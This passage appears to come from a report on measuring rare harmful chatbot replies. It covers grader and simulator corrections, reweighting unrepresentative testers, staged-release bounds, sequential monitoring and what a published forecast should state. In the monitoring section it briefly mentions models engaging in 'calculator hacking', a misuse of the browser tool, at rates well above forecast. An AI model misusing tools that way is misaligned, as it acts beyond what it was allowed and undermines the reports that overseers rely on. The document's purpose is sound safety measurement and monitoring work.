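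At low rates the advantage mostly disappears. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a real sample of 10,000 contains one harmful conversation on average, and the standard error is as large as the rate. Adding a simulated rate doesn't help. If the evaluator predicts that rate for every conversation, it appears in both the average prediction and the average error and cancels out, leaving only the rate in the real sample.

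Predictions reduce the error only if they identify individual harmful conversations. For yes-or-no predictions of a rare event, $\operatorname{Var}(f-y)$ is roughly the rate of missed harms plus the rate of false alarms, and this sum must be smaller than the rate of harm. If half of all conversations are harmful, a predictor can be wrong up to 25% of the time and still help. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it can be wrong only about 0.01% of the time.

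A very good grader can meet that standard. If it catches nine in ten harmful conversations and raises one false alarm for every ten harmful ones, 10,000 human labels give a standard error of 45% of the rate instead of 100%. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate still takes about 200,000 labels.

Arawjo's rule of thumb uses the squared correlation between machine and human labels. Correction is worthwhile from about 0.4, and the grader is too poor to use below 0.2. For rare events, the squared correlation is close to the share of harms the grader catches times the share of its flags that are correct. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a grader that catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 has a squared correlation of only 0.07. People's time is then better spent reading all the flagged conversations, as described earlier.

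Even a perfect user simulator tracks real outcomes less closely than a grader does, because a grader reads what happened in a conversation, while a simulator can only predict how risky the conversation is. Suppose all the harm comes from 1% of opening messages, each with a 1% chance of leading to a harmful conversation, and the simulator identifies every one of them. Its predictions would still have a squared correlation of only about 0.01 with the outcomes, because 99 out of 100 risky conversations end harmlessly.

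Such a simulator is more useful for choosing which real conversations people should read. Out of a million conversations, the 10,000 it ranks as riskiest would contain about 100 harmful ones, while a random 10,000 would contain one. People still have to sample the rest in case the simulator missed some harmful ones.

Before release, evaluators can correct grader errors this way, because people can label the new model's replies to old prefixes. But no real user has talked to the new model yet, so evaluators cannot correct errors in simulated user behaviour this way.

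### When the real sample is unrepresentative

The first people to use a new model are often volunteers or employees, who may differ from later users. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) study the related problem of estimating how a target population would rate a chatbot's replies when the human ratings come from a different group and some raters drop out. They also use persona ratings, which a language model produces while imitating a person with certain traits. These personas judge replies and do not play users.

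Their estimator adds weights to the correction. A model $\hat\mu$ learns to predict human ratings from the persona rating, the rater's traits and the text. A weight $\hat\alpha$ shows how much more common each kind of case is in the target population than among the completed ratings:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\mu(\tilde x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat\alpha(x_j)\bigl(y_j-\hat\mu(x_j)\bigr)$$

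Like the doubly robust method for logged conversations, this method can tolerate a poor model or poor weights, but not both. More exactly, the product of the model's error and the weights' error has to shrink quickly enough as the data grow.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating. On two partly synthetic datasets, the intervals from their method did so 93% and 86% of the time on average. Intervals from an improved version of prediction-powered inference, which ignores the differences between groups, did so 0% and 1% of the time. These results support the weighting, but GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings in the first dataset, and the researchers made most persona ratings in the second by adding errors to real human ratings. Both datasets concern average scores for helpfulness or harmfulness, which are much easier to estimate than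 a rare rate.

The method also assumes that people with the same recorded traits would give the same ratings in both groups. For early testers, the equivalent assumption is that a volunteer and an ordinary user with the same recorded traits and requests would get harmful outputs equally often. That may be wrong if volunteers know more than ordinary users about how chatbots fail.

Reweighting test conversations to match the public cannot make up for harmful replies that never occurred in the test. Suppose users in crisis account for one conversation in 1,000 among the public but one in 5,000 among testers, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 2% of these conversations. In 100,000 tester conversations, 20 involve a user in crisis, and there is a 67% chance that none of those 20 contains a harmful reply. In that case, the estimated rate of harmful replies to users in crisis is zero, even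 if each of their conversations is given a weight of five.

### Staged release as a measurement

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small share of users and expands access if the results are acceptable. Choosing those users at random removes the selection bias that comes with volunteers. The other users stay on the old model as a comparison group, so world events and seasonal habits affect both groups alike. Assigning each user, rather than each message, to a model keeps every conversation on one model.

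The 3/n bound for a sample without harmful replies extends to samples with a few. If harmful replies occur independently, the 95% upper bounds are:

| Harmful replies in $n$ | Upper bound on the rate | If $n$ is 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 per million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 per million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 per million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 per million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 per million |

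If a service that sends 100 million replies a day released a model to 1% of its users, it would collect a million replies in one day. If none were harmful, the evaluator could rule out rates above three per million, but a full release could still produce up to 300 harmful replies a day. Running the 1% release for a hundred days would give as many replies as one day of full release, and could also reveal harms that take weeks to develop.

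These bounds apply to harms that a grader already looks for. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. The lowest rate they could count on detecting, $\theta_\star$, therefore had to satisfy

$$\Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(n,\theta_\star)<10\right]\le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

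which gives about $20/n$ and explains their threshold of roughly 0.003%. In a first stage of 10,000 replies, the audit could miss a new kind of misbehaviour that occurred once in 600.

### Choosing the next stage

An evaluator can use the upper bound $u$ from one stage to limit the size of the next. If the developer will accept at most $H$ expected harmful replies in the next stage, even when the rate is as high as the bound allows, then

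$$n_{\text{next}} \le \frac{H}{u}$$

If none of the first $n$ replies is harmful, the bound $u$ is $3/n$, so the next stage can be $H/3$ times as large. With $H=30$, a first stage of 10,000 replies with no harm can be followed by a stage of 100,000. If one reply in that second stage is harmful, the bound becomes 4.7 in 110,000, or 43 per million, and the third stage can have about 700,000 replies.

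If $H$ is 3 or less, the stages never grow. So when even three cases would be unacceptable, a developer cannot justify expansion by counting cases and needs other evidence that the rate is low.

Persson and colleagues treat the size of a human pilot study as a balance of costs. Let $c$ be the cost of exposing one person in the pilot, $N$ the number of people who would receive the product later, and $\ell$ the expected loss per person from a wrong decision. The best pilot size $n_p$ minimises

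$$n_p\,c + N\,\ell\,\Pr\left[\text{the combined estimate is wrong by more than } \kappa\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest error that would not affect the decision. The pilot should be larger when a bad release would cost more or when the product is less like those used to calibrate the simulation. This gives a way to think about the trade-off, but its weak point for a new chatbot is the probability in the formula. That depends on how wrong the simulation might be, which is what the pilot is meant to find out.

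### Looking at the data more than once

A developer who checks the results every day has many chances to be misled by a lucky run. A 95% bound is wrong up to 5% of the time at each check, and the chance that at least one of several bounds is wrong is higher. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With five checks, each is allowed a 1% chance of error, and the bound after $n$ harmless replies rises from $3.0/n$ to $4.6/n$.

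If nobody knows how many checks there will be, the first can get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The total never exceeds 5%. At the $k$th check, the bound after $n$ harmless replies is

$$\frac{3.0+0.7k}{n}$$

so even the tenth check needs only about three times as much data as a single one.

Extra checks that can only stop a release do not weaken its safety claim, but they can distort the reported rate. Suppose the true rate is one harmful conversation in 10,000, and the developer stops at the first harmful one. Dividing one by the number of conversations up to that point would give an estimate about nine times too high on average, because a very early failure produces a very high rate.

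For continuous monitoring, an evaluator can compare the forecast rate $p_0$ with a worse rate $p_1$. After $k$ harmful replies in $n$, the likelihood ratio is approximately

$$L = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k} e^{-n(p_1-p_0)}$$

If the forecast is right, the chance that $L$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the evaluator checks it. The evaluator can therefore stop the release as soon as $L$ reaches 20.

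A very small first stage would probably have exposed OpenAI's largest forecast error, which was for calculator hacking, a misuse of the browser tool. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies. With $p_1$ set at ten times that rate, two flagged replies among the first 10,500 would have been enough to stop the release. At the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, there was an 88% chance of seeing at least two.

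Smaller errors at lower rates take much longer to find. For extremism, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000 and the real rate was 4.6, so a single test at the 5% level would have needed about 200,000 replies for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it checked its GPT-5.6 Sol predictions against employees' real coding work. Employees are a convenient first group, but their work is weak evidence of how members of the public would use a chatbot.

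### What a published forecast should state

OpenAI's registration for GPT-5.4 is a good model, because it fixed the categories, measurement window and scoring rule along with the forecasts. A forecast from simulated users needs the same information and some more:

- What it counts: replies or conversations, which users and products, and which model version, system prompt and safeguards.
- How it labels harm: the exact grader, which must stay the same after release, and its known error rates.
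- How the evaluator produced it: the version of the simulator, the source of its training logs, any personas and their weights, and any correction from past models.
- The raw counts: simulated conversations, harmful ones, and those that stopped early because the simulator was unreliable.
- A range as well as a single rate, including uncertainty about user behaviour.
- A simple comparison, such as the previous model's real rate.
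- When and how the outcome will be measured, including the sample size and scoring rule.

A range shows how confident the evaluator was, which a single rate does not. If an evaluator publishes many 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the real rate. OpenAI's scoring rule gave most weight to common misbehaviour, so for rare harms evaluators should also report the multiplicative error.

The sample also has to be large enough to show if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the forecast is one harmful reply per million and the evaluator checks 700,000 replies. Finding two or fewer harmful ones would be unsurprising, but there would be a 65% chance of that even if the true rate were three times the forecast.

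Developers may also change a model because of a bad forecast. The original forecast then no longer applies, so they should publish a new one for the changed model and keep the old one on record.

A forecast that others could score might read, "In a random sample of 500,000 replies to adult users of the public chat product between days 7 and 21 after release, the named grader will flag 5 in 100,000, with a 90% range of 2 to 12." If the grader flagged 40 replies, the rate would be 8 in 100,000, which is 1.6 times the forecast but within the range. If it flagged 100, the rate would be 20 in 100,000, which is 4 times the forecast and outside the range.
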